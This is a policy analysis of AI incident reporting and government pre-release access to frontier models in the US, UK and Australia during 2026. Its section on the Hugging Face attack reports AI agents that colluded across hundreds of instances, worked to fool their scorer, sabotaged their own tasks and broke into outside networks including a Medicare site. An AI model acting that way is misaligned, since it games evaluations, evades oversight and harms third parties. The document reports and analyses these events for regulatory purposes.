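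Slow publication makes sense for such cases, because announcing a flaw before the owner has fixed it would invite attackers. The Medicare portal had been offline for only a day when the framework came out. But the developer should still warn the victim privately and quickly, before any public notice. Australian officials learned of the framework from news reports and couldn't tell whether OpenAI was about to publish their case. One of them planned to ask the company to say nothing without mutual agreement. A government can't easily plan its own announcement if the developer has sent it only one email, to the wrong inbox.

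### The outside investigation

Most of what governments and the public know about the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI. The main exception is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. OpenAI gave them over a thousand complete transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

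They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. One agent coordinated much of the effort to cheat, handing out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

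OpenAI's report describes agents that tried to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that many already knew their tasks couldn't be solved. If that is right, removing impossible tasks would help much more than guarding the answers more closely, which would leave the main motive in place. Officials who had only OpenAI's report might have asked for closer guarding of the answers.

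However, the investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's own inquiry and planned fixes. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked for only this period. The investigators therefore didn't examine who at OpenAI knew what and when, which a regulator would need to know to judge whether a report was late. The legal deadlines in the Hugging Face case depend on the date of 20 July, which is supported mainly by OpenAI's own account, although Hugging Face would know when OpenAI contacted it.

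OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from what they flag, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is reassuring, but readers can't check it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called the terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has when it investigates American plane crashes, where it doesn't need the airline's permission to examine the weeks before the crash. If companies won't agree to this, the commenter wanted a law to compel it after serious incidents, which seems right for the worst cases.

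METR has since argued for independent investigations that go further, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would establish which models and safeguards were involved and whether the agents had deceived people or colluded. They would then trace the behaviour to its cause, such as a training run that had rewarded it, and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. METR says this could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner. These investigations could not meet a five-day deadline, so governments would need a quick notice from the company and a later report from independent investigators.

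### A channel between the United States and China

In September 2026, the United States announced a communication channel with China for AI incidents. The incidents that summer show why it could be useful. Hugging Face had thousands of recorded events to study and still couldn't tell whose model had attacked it. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese government site in the same way, Chinese officials might think the American state was attacking them, and a prompt message from Washington could correct them.

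But the US government can pass on only what it knows. If the company took as long to tell it as OpenAI took to tell Australia, the message would arrive about a month after the company discovered the break-in and nearly three months after the break-in happened. Chinese investigators would probably have found the intrusion long before then and drawn their own conclusions. The channel would help only if developers told their own government within hours of suspecting that an agent had entered a foreign state's systems. The deadlines for AI developers in California, New York and the EU are all much longer than that.

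## Disputes between governments over early access, 2026

The US government had been testing some frontier models before release since 2024. In 2026 it sought access to more of them, and its requests soon affected which other governments could see new models.

On 5 May, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, and staff from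 other agencies could take part, in classified facilities if necessary. The announcement says the agreements support information sharing but doesn't specify which information.

### Up to 30 days of access

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that gave security agencies a larger role. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Through it, a developer could:

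- ask whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model"
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with officials to choose those partners, who would use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using classified tests of hacking skill. Biden's order required reporting mainly on the basis of training compute. The hypothetical trillion-parameter model fell just below Biden's threshold but was unexpectedly good at hacking, so the NSA might well cover it. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping people make pathogens might not be covered.

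An earlier draft, which the White House dropped in May, would have allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to a lobbying firm's analysis, BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In AISI's three-tier pilot, expert tests begin between ten days and three weeks after the testers receive a model. As a rough guide, that schedule would leave between nine and 20 days for expert tests if access lasted 30 days, more than two months if it lasted 90, and at most four days if it lasted 14. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offers only a week still complies.

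Under the order, the government mostly gets access to the model itself. The order doesn't call for training plans, compute figures or incident reports, though the Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more questions about their models' design, training data and test results. The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where agencies and AI companies can coordinate fixes for software flaws. The Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

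Access shortly before release can also come weeks after a developer discovers what its model can do. Suppose the developer discovers the invented model's hacking skill in late May and plans to release the model to partners on 1 September. Even with the full 30 days, officials would first see the model on 2 August, nine or ten weeks after the discovery. The developer could ask in May whether the model was covered, but it doesn't have to.

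### A framework that outsiders can't read

On 3 August, a White House official said that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with invited companies and told them the White House would not publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was still unpublished in mid-October.

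What the public knows about its contents comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. They told the reporters of Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that:

- the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either
- it excludes open models
- during the review, the model must be in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it
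- officials from several agencies carry out the review
- officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, rather than early versions

Axios doesn't make clear whose employees the limits on access apply to. If they apply to the developer's own employees, they would restrict internal deployment, which neither California nor the EU does directly. Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. If an open model's hacking skill warrants a review, the review has to come before release.

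There is a good case for keeping the NSA's tests secret, since a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. That argument doesn't apply to the review procedure, such as how long a review takes, who conducts it and how a company can dispute the result. The order classifies the tests but not the framework. Asked about this, the White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

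The secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry fears that companies left out of the briefing won't volunteer for reviews they know little about. Fortune (2026) reported that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework.

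### Can a company refuse?

Formally, a company can refuse a review without penalty. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. Just Security argues that Trump couldn't lawfully have used the order to impose licensing anyway, because the order relies on no statute that would allow it.

But the administration had other powers. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described this as a ban on use by foreigners. Other accounts say the public lost access altogether, perhaps because Anthropic couldn't easily check every user's nationality. By September, Anthropic was offering a newer version of Fable to the public.

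Two weeks later, before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed officials the models and, at their request, initially released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news". OpenAI said it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the models for a broad launch.

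The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events turned a voluntary scheme into licensing, because every developer now knows what might happen if it declines a request. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but people with quite different politics reached the same conclusion. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the scheme "de facto licensing" and expected it to be more burdensome than Biden's rules. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, had made much the same argument in June.

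The administration responds that the framework is voluntary and that the order expressly rules out licensing. That describes the order accurately, and no public evidence shows that the export controls were meant to punish Anthropic for refusing a review. The framework didn't yet exist when the controls were imposed, and the stated reason for them was security. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

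The launch of GPT-5.6 is better evidence for the critics. Two weeks after the government restricted a rival's product, OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request and then waited for permission. This is close to licensing, but without the published standards, deadlines and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally include. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former adviser to Biden, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

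The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or delaying one company's release to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened. Kolt and colleagues wanted the officials who receive such information to be independent enough to act impartially, but outsiders have no way to check whether the officials in this process are.

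### The request to withhold models from Britain

Under the order, the US government reviews models before other trusted partners get access. The order doesn't specify whether a foreign government can be a partner, and in August the people who spoke to Axios didn't know. The question matters to AISI, which can test American models only if the developers agree.

In September, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the institute had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had explained that no organisation outside the US had access to it. De Zoete added that AISI still saw some of the most capable models before release and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

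On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

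On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", The Indian Express reported. Bloomberg, in an article carried by NDTV Profit, said this reversed a US policy.

| Claim | Who made it | On the record? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 | AISI's director | Yes |
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | AISI's director | Yes |
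| The White House asked two companies to withhold models from AISI | Unnamed American and British sources | No |
| The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director | Politico | No |
| AISI lost access to new models more widely | Never confirmed by ministers | No |
| AISI is testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan | Yes |
| AISI has received Mythos 5.1 | Nobody | No |

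The request probably happened, since officials on both sides confirmed it, though anonymously. It is less clear that the request explains the missing Mythos model, because Anthropic told AISI who could use the model but, according to Bloomberg, not why. The test of GPT-6 Astra doesn't contradict the reported policy, because American officials may have finished reviewing that model before it took place.

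The one model Narayan named in his announcement comes from Google, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He also spoke of working with Washington to "retain" access, which avoids admitting that Britain had lost any. He said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". That warning seems fair, because neither government has published terms that would stop Washington from making the same request again. The lack of such terms strengthens the case for a British legal right of access.

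Even a short American head start would leave AISI with much less time. With GPT-5.6, 12 days passed between the limited release and the reported clearance for a broad release. If AISI had received a model at the start of such a period, its experts would have had at most two days before the public launch. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, as they did with o1 in 2024.

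### CAISI becomes CAISSI

In late September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that the order gave the new term the same legal definition as the old one, at least for now. The new name therefore doesn't mean that the centre tests a different kind of system.

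*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it influence and money, and both groups could be right.

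The centre needs the money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. It also has no permanent director. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

The Associated Press reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress began asking why its AI safety reports had stopped appearing. The halt isn't complete. NIST lists a CAISSI guide to preparing for incidents during training and testing, which must be recent because it uses the centre's new name, and assessments of two Chinese open models released in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. But a good-practice guide can't replace results on the American models that CAISSI sees before release. If officials softened a finding about one of those models, nobody outside could compare it with a published report.

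NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main contact in government and puts it in charge of unclassified tests. The NSA decides which models the June order covers, which is the most sensitive decision under the order. NIST's description also makes CAISSI responsible for opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, an awkward task for a body whose foreign partners rely on its technical judgement.

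### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary but "morally binding", according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly for dangers involving hacking, biology, chemistry and unauthorised access to computer systems. Each is also to commission outside audits and create an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure managers fix the problems.

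On 3 December, officials met the companies and set dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
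| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The order of these steps is odd because the auditors start a month before the companies must have minimum standards, and the boards may review compliance on the day those standards are due. Still, the public will be able to check whether each company has announced its process by the end of the year.

The Accord gives the government very little information directly. The audit reports go to the companies' own boards, and the published terms include no duty to give officials test results, early access or notice of incidents. If OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems next year, OpenAI could tell no government without breaking any of the published terms. The Associated Press noted in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the promises. The audits could help indirectly if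 they led companies to find and fix problems sooner.

In early October, Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its work includes reviewing how AI companies report breaches, and it has 120 days to recommend policy, which makes its recommendations due around the start of February 2027. They could include a federal duty to report incidents, but another voluntary scheme is more likely because Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing".

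### Bills in Congress

Only Congress could replace these arrangements with a lasting duty. Several proposals would do part of this:

- The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would set federal rules for frontier AI and override at least some state laws.
- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment.
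- A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers transparency, risk assessment and security testing of frontier models.

The Center for American Progress sees the FRONTIER Act and another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to fill the gaps it describes. It wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. The president would have to disclose each use of the power, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress could overrule it. This would be stricter than the June order because companies could no longer refuse, but it would also protect them better than the present arrangement does.

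The Democrats' new majorities are too small to override a veto without many Republican votes. Most bills also need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would need some Republican support just to send them to Trump.

A compromise is possible, because the White House wants to replace the state rules and many Democrats want compulsory reporting or testing. But Trahan and Obernolte would first have to settle their disagreement over stricter state laws, so a federal reporting requirement seems unlikely in early 2027.

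Congress can still investigate without Trump's signature. From January, Democrats will chair the committees that can hold hearings and subpoena documents. Several senators wrote to the administration about the framework in the summer. The new chairs could demand a copy of the framework and an explanation of the GPT-5.6 launch and the missing CAISSI reports. They could review the framework's classified parts in closed session.

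## Plans to make reporting compulsory in the UK and Australia

AISI has no legal right to test anyone's model, so British officials could only negotiate when their access to new American models came into doubt in September 2026. Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). By the end of November 2026, the government hadn't introduced a bill to do this.

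### From promise to review

At first the new government moved towards a law. It agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult soon on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It also promised to give AISI a legal basis in an act of Parliament.

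The LabourList article, from December 2025, attributed the lack of a bill to "competing priorities". In November 2026, the government told a parliamentary committee that it would keep the existing framework under review, but did not commit to an AI bill, a new regulator or a statutory AISI (Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*). The lack of a commitment on AISI is the most surprising, because ministers could establish the institute in law without giving it any power over companies.

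In evidence published by UK Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave three reasons for waiting: fixed rules may not suit such a fast-changing technology, existing law already covers AI, and AISI complements the existing regulators. The first is a good reason not to write a compute threshold into an act that is hard to amend, but it is a weak objection to making a company report that its agent has broken into someone's network, because that duty could stay the same however models change.

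Another reason was that voluntary access seemed to work. In May 2026, a minister told the Commons that AISI was one of the only labs in the world that had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models (Westminster Brief's *Artificial intelligence*). But four months later, AISI's director told Parliament that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave Narayan a seat at Cabinet. After the attack on Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ask Narayan what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In a letter to another committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".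 According to Liam Byrne, who chairs that committee, senior officials admitted to it three weeks later that the government hadn't decided how or when to act.

Backbenchers have tried to legislate faster than the government. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill as the latest in a series of private members' bills to curb or control AI. Such bills rarely become law without the government's support. In a Lords debate in June, one peer suggested that a cross-party committee of both Houses take evidence on an AI bill before Parliament considered it (Parallel Parliament (2026)). This would add some months, but the committee might spot a narrow definition like the one that probably kept the Hugging Face attack outside California's law.

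### What a developer can refuse today

No law requires a developer to show AISI a new model, or to tell AISI if one of the developer's agents escapes from a test.

Other laws may still require a report to somebody else. If a British company loses personal data in a way that puts people at risk, it normally has 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator. A developer that sells its models in the EU also has duties to the AI Office, which must keep what it receives confidential. Member states' authorities can ask for that information, but the UK isn't a member state. British officials could therefore learn about an incident later than officials in Brussels, or not at all.

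### The human rights committee's bill

On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026), in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, took more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings, mostly about harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that people can't challenge.

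The committee found that large AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their models, even though those organisations are often less able to spot a risk or prevent harm. A hospital, for example, might be liable for a mistake by a model whose training and test results it has never seen. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that British regulators can't test AI systems before release or block the release of any that pose an unacceptable risk.

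Under the committee's bill, the riskiest uses of AI would be illegal and some other high-risk systems would need approval in advance. Developers and users would have to be open about their systems at every stage, and a single independent regulator could punish those who broke the rules. The bill would help people affected by AI decisions more than officials who want to know what a frontier developer is training. For example, a rule requiring employers to tell staff when they use AI to assess them would not alert the government to a model with unexpected hacking skill.

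### "Guardrails for growth"

The second report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), deals much more directly with frontier developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published it on 18 November, and it identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The committee's eleven members belong to Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats.

At a hearing on 13 October, the committee questioned former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then AISI and senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). It agreed its report only four weeks later, though it had also taken evidence on AI earlier in the year. The report is a quick response based largely on testimony, so it is good evidence of what companies and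 officials admit but weaker evidence that the proposed remedies would work.

The committee found that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Even if every developer gave AISI access to every model, action on such disagreements still wouldn't be guaranteed. The committee wants legal powers to obtain access, and a requirement that developers of designated high-risk systems also give independent evaluators meaningful access.

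The developers assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the committee heard that each company sets its own safety threshold and decides whether its models meet it, according to Society for Computers & Law. Two companies could therefore test equally dangerous models and, in good faith, reach opposite conclusions about whether they are safe. The committee wants developers to give evidence for their claims, and it wants a regulator with the power to require independent checks.

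Companies would also have to produce safety assessments, open to independent scrutiny, before they deployed high-risk systems. They would need a new assessment after any material change in a system's capabilities, use or safeguards. This is stricter than the EU's Code of Practice, under which the AI Office might not receive a Model Report until the day of release or slightly later. But a system would first have to be designated high-risk, and a regulator can't do that if it doesn't know the system exists, so the scheme would also need something like the EU's early notice.

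The committee wants compulsory reports of near misses as well as incidents. That would go further than California, New York or the EU, which set no separate deadline for reporting near misses. The events of 2026 support this part of the plan more strongly than the rest, since OpenAI's staff had noticed agents misusing its internal network two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. The definition of a near miss would still have to exclude trivial anomalies.

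Former employees said that commercial pressure, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives discourage staff from raising concerns. The committee recommends protected channels for doing so. British employment law already protects many whistleblowers, but it's not clear that it would help an engineer in San Francisco, where much of the relevant knowledge is. Staff there would benefit mainly from having a British official with the job of receiving disclosures and the power to follow them up.

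The table shows how the proposals would apply to the invented trillion-parameter model, assuming that the regulator has designated it as high-risk and that its developer is subject to British law.

| Event | UK now | Under the committee's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: tests reveal unexpected hacking skill | The developer may tell AISI | A new assessment; the regulator could pause training |
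| July: an agent escapes from a test but harms nobody | The developer may tell AISI | A compulsory report of a near miss |
| 1 September: planned release | The developer decides | An independently scrutinised assessment first; the regulator could delay release |
| October: the developer weakens the filters | The developer may tell AISI | A new assessment; the regulator could suspend the service |

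### Why a separate regulator

The committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules.

Ministers will find their part difficult. Researchers disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, as Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. But developers face the same uncertainty when they set their own thresholds and, unlike ministers, they can't be voted out.

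The argument for keeping AISI out of enforcement is that companies tell it things they might hide from a regulator, such as known weaknesses in their safeguards. American pilots' confidential safety reports depend on a similar separation, since they go to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator.

However, AISI and the regulator would not be fully separate, because AISI's evidence would inform the decisions that the regulator enforces. A company that showed AISI a weakness might face an order based on it a month later. Parliament would have to decide what AISI may pass on to the regulator. One reasonable rule would let AISI keep a weakness confidential if the company had fixed it, but require AISI to tell the regulator about a severe weakness that the company refused to fix.

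A second body would also need staff. The committee warns that the government can't manage AI safety without the right skills, and few people have them. If the regulator hired such people from AISI, Britain's tests could get worse even as it gained new legal powers.

### What the government has proposed instead

Ministers already have one suitable bill before Parliament. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers the computer networks behind essential services, and ministers added data centres because of the cyber risks they face. As introduced in 2025, it would require the organisations it covers to send a first notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. In October 2026, the government proposed changes to the bill on serious incidents and near misses.

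Amending this bill would be much faster than starting a new one. A cybersecurity law is also a natural place for a duty to report an agent that breaks into a network. It is less suited to requiring developers to report test results showing that a model can help someone make a pathogen, because no network has failed. The business committee promised to test the proposed protections against the evidence it heard. A month later, the committee still listed compulsory incident reporting among the things Britain lacked.

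On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other parliamentary committees, that AI was at a "tipping point". He read out parts of a letter in which AISI said it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). He also revealed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that the authorities hadn't yet identified the attackers.

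Burnham wants countries to agree on four safeguards, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

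He hopes the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester Compact" that includes these during Britain's presidency of the group. AISI is to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and the leaders' summit in Manchester is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A developer could train the invented model three times in a row between Burnham's announcement and that summit.

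The second and third safeguards are close to what the business committee recommended for Britain. But Burnham only asked companies to be transparent and work with AISI. His government is proposing an international agreement on incident reporting while AISI has no right to receive such reports in Britain. A British law would give his negotiators a working example to show other countries, and it would remain in force if the talks failed. They may well fail, since most frontier developers are American and President Trump has rejected the need for international guardrails.

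The business committee had already warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It also asked ministers to publish their aims for the G20 presidency, with milestones, within three months (by 18 February 2027). The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so its formal reply to "Guardrails for growth" is due by 18 January 2027. Even if ministers accept the whole plan, the new duties probably won't apply before 2028.

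### Australia

Australia has a more direct reason to act, because OpenAI took about a month to tell it that an agent had broken into a Medicare website. Australia proposed standards on 10 November 2026. A parliamentary inquiry has advised on embedded evaluators (outside experts who work inside a developer), deadlines for reports, and limits on how regulators use the reports.

These three measures would work best together. A deadline of a few days would have brought the Medicare report forward by several weeks, but it wouldn't have shortened the nearly eight weeks it took OpenAI to discover the breach. Embedded evaluators could shorten that delay by checking whether the company's monitoring would notice a break-in, though they couldn't read billions of test runs themselves.

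Limits on how regulators use reports matter more than usual in a case like this, because the Australian state was both the victim and the authority that would receive the report. Without such limits, the company's lawyers would probably want to check every sentence before sending the report, which would delay it when the victim needs it quickly.

### Can Britain regulate companies that sit abroad?

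The business committee accepts that most of the leading models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. This is a serious difficulty for only some of its proposals.

Britain can set conditions for products sold there, as the EU does. It already makes foreign internet companies follow the Online Safety Act. The regulator Ofcom reports that several pornography services, including the foreign-based xHamster, have begun using software to detect known illegal images. Britain would have much less control over a model that an American company uses only internally, although the worst incidents of 2026 began with internal use. It has the least control over open models, many of which come from Chinese developers.

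A British right to test models could also conflict with American policy. If the White House again asked a company to keep a model from AISI, the company couldn't satisfy both governments. If British law instead barred the sale of a model until AISI had tested it, an American delay would postpone the British launch. Under the present arrangement, such a delay can mean that the model launches without a British test.

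### Would companies stay away?

Companies might respond by not offering their best models in Britain. The threat is more credible than it would be in the EU, which has more than six times as many people. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer makes a profit of £200 million a year in Britain. It would stay if reporting cost it £2 million, or if a safety review delayed a launch by six weeks, which would lose it at most about £23 million.

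Even an order that stopped the sale of a model in Britain would cost the company no more than choosing to withdraw it from the British market. But an order to pause training could cost a developer sales worldwide, and the developer might avoid it by moving its staff and computers out of Britain. That gives Parliament a reason to start with reporting and access, and to consider carefully how far a power over training should reach.

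There is some evidence that developers would rather adapt than leave. The competition regulator says Meta changed the terms of its AI agent, Muse, to make them fairer to British consumers. Most large developers also signed the EU's Code of Practice. But rewriting some terms is much easier than handing over an unreleased model. Britain could reduce the burden on developers by accepting a report written for the EU or California if it contained the necessary facts.

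### Small firms

In *AI & Human Rights*, written for the law firm Brabners, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) say people in the technology sector fear that excessive regulation could stifle British innovation. They add that a single regulator for every industry might apply the same rules to very different businesses and lack specialist knowledge of each. This is a fair criticism of the human rights committee's bill, which covers the whole supply chain, though the committee wants lighter duties for low-risk systems.

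The criticism that compulsory reporting would burden small companies is weak if the law covers only frontier developers. Training the invented model takes about 50 million chip-hours, or around $100 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour, and the model still falls just short of California's threshold. A small company can't cross such a threshold by accident. The law would have to make clear, though, that a start-up that adapts someone else's model doesn't inherit all the duties of the company that trained it.

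OpenAI now wants compulsory safety rules aimed at the biggest companies. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* notes that OpenAI stands to benefit, since rich companies can afford expensive independent tests and may gain an advantage over rivals that can't. The risk of being put at a disadvantage is greater for a new frontier developer than for an ordinary small firm. Parliament could reduce that risk by having AISI run some of the tests at public expense.

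Small firms might benefit from the duties on large ones. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argued that well-designed regulation can speed up AI adoption by increasing public trust, though there is little direct evidence for this. Small firms also seem likely to benefit in a more practical way, by learning of serious faults in the models they build on. A ten-person company can't investigate a frontier model itself, and would have to rely on a regulator to make the developer disclose such a fault.
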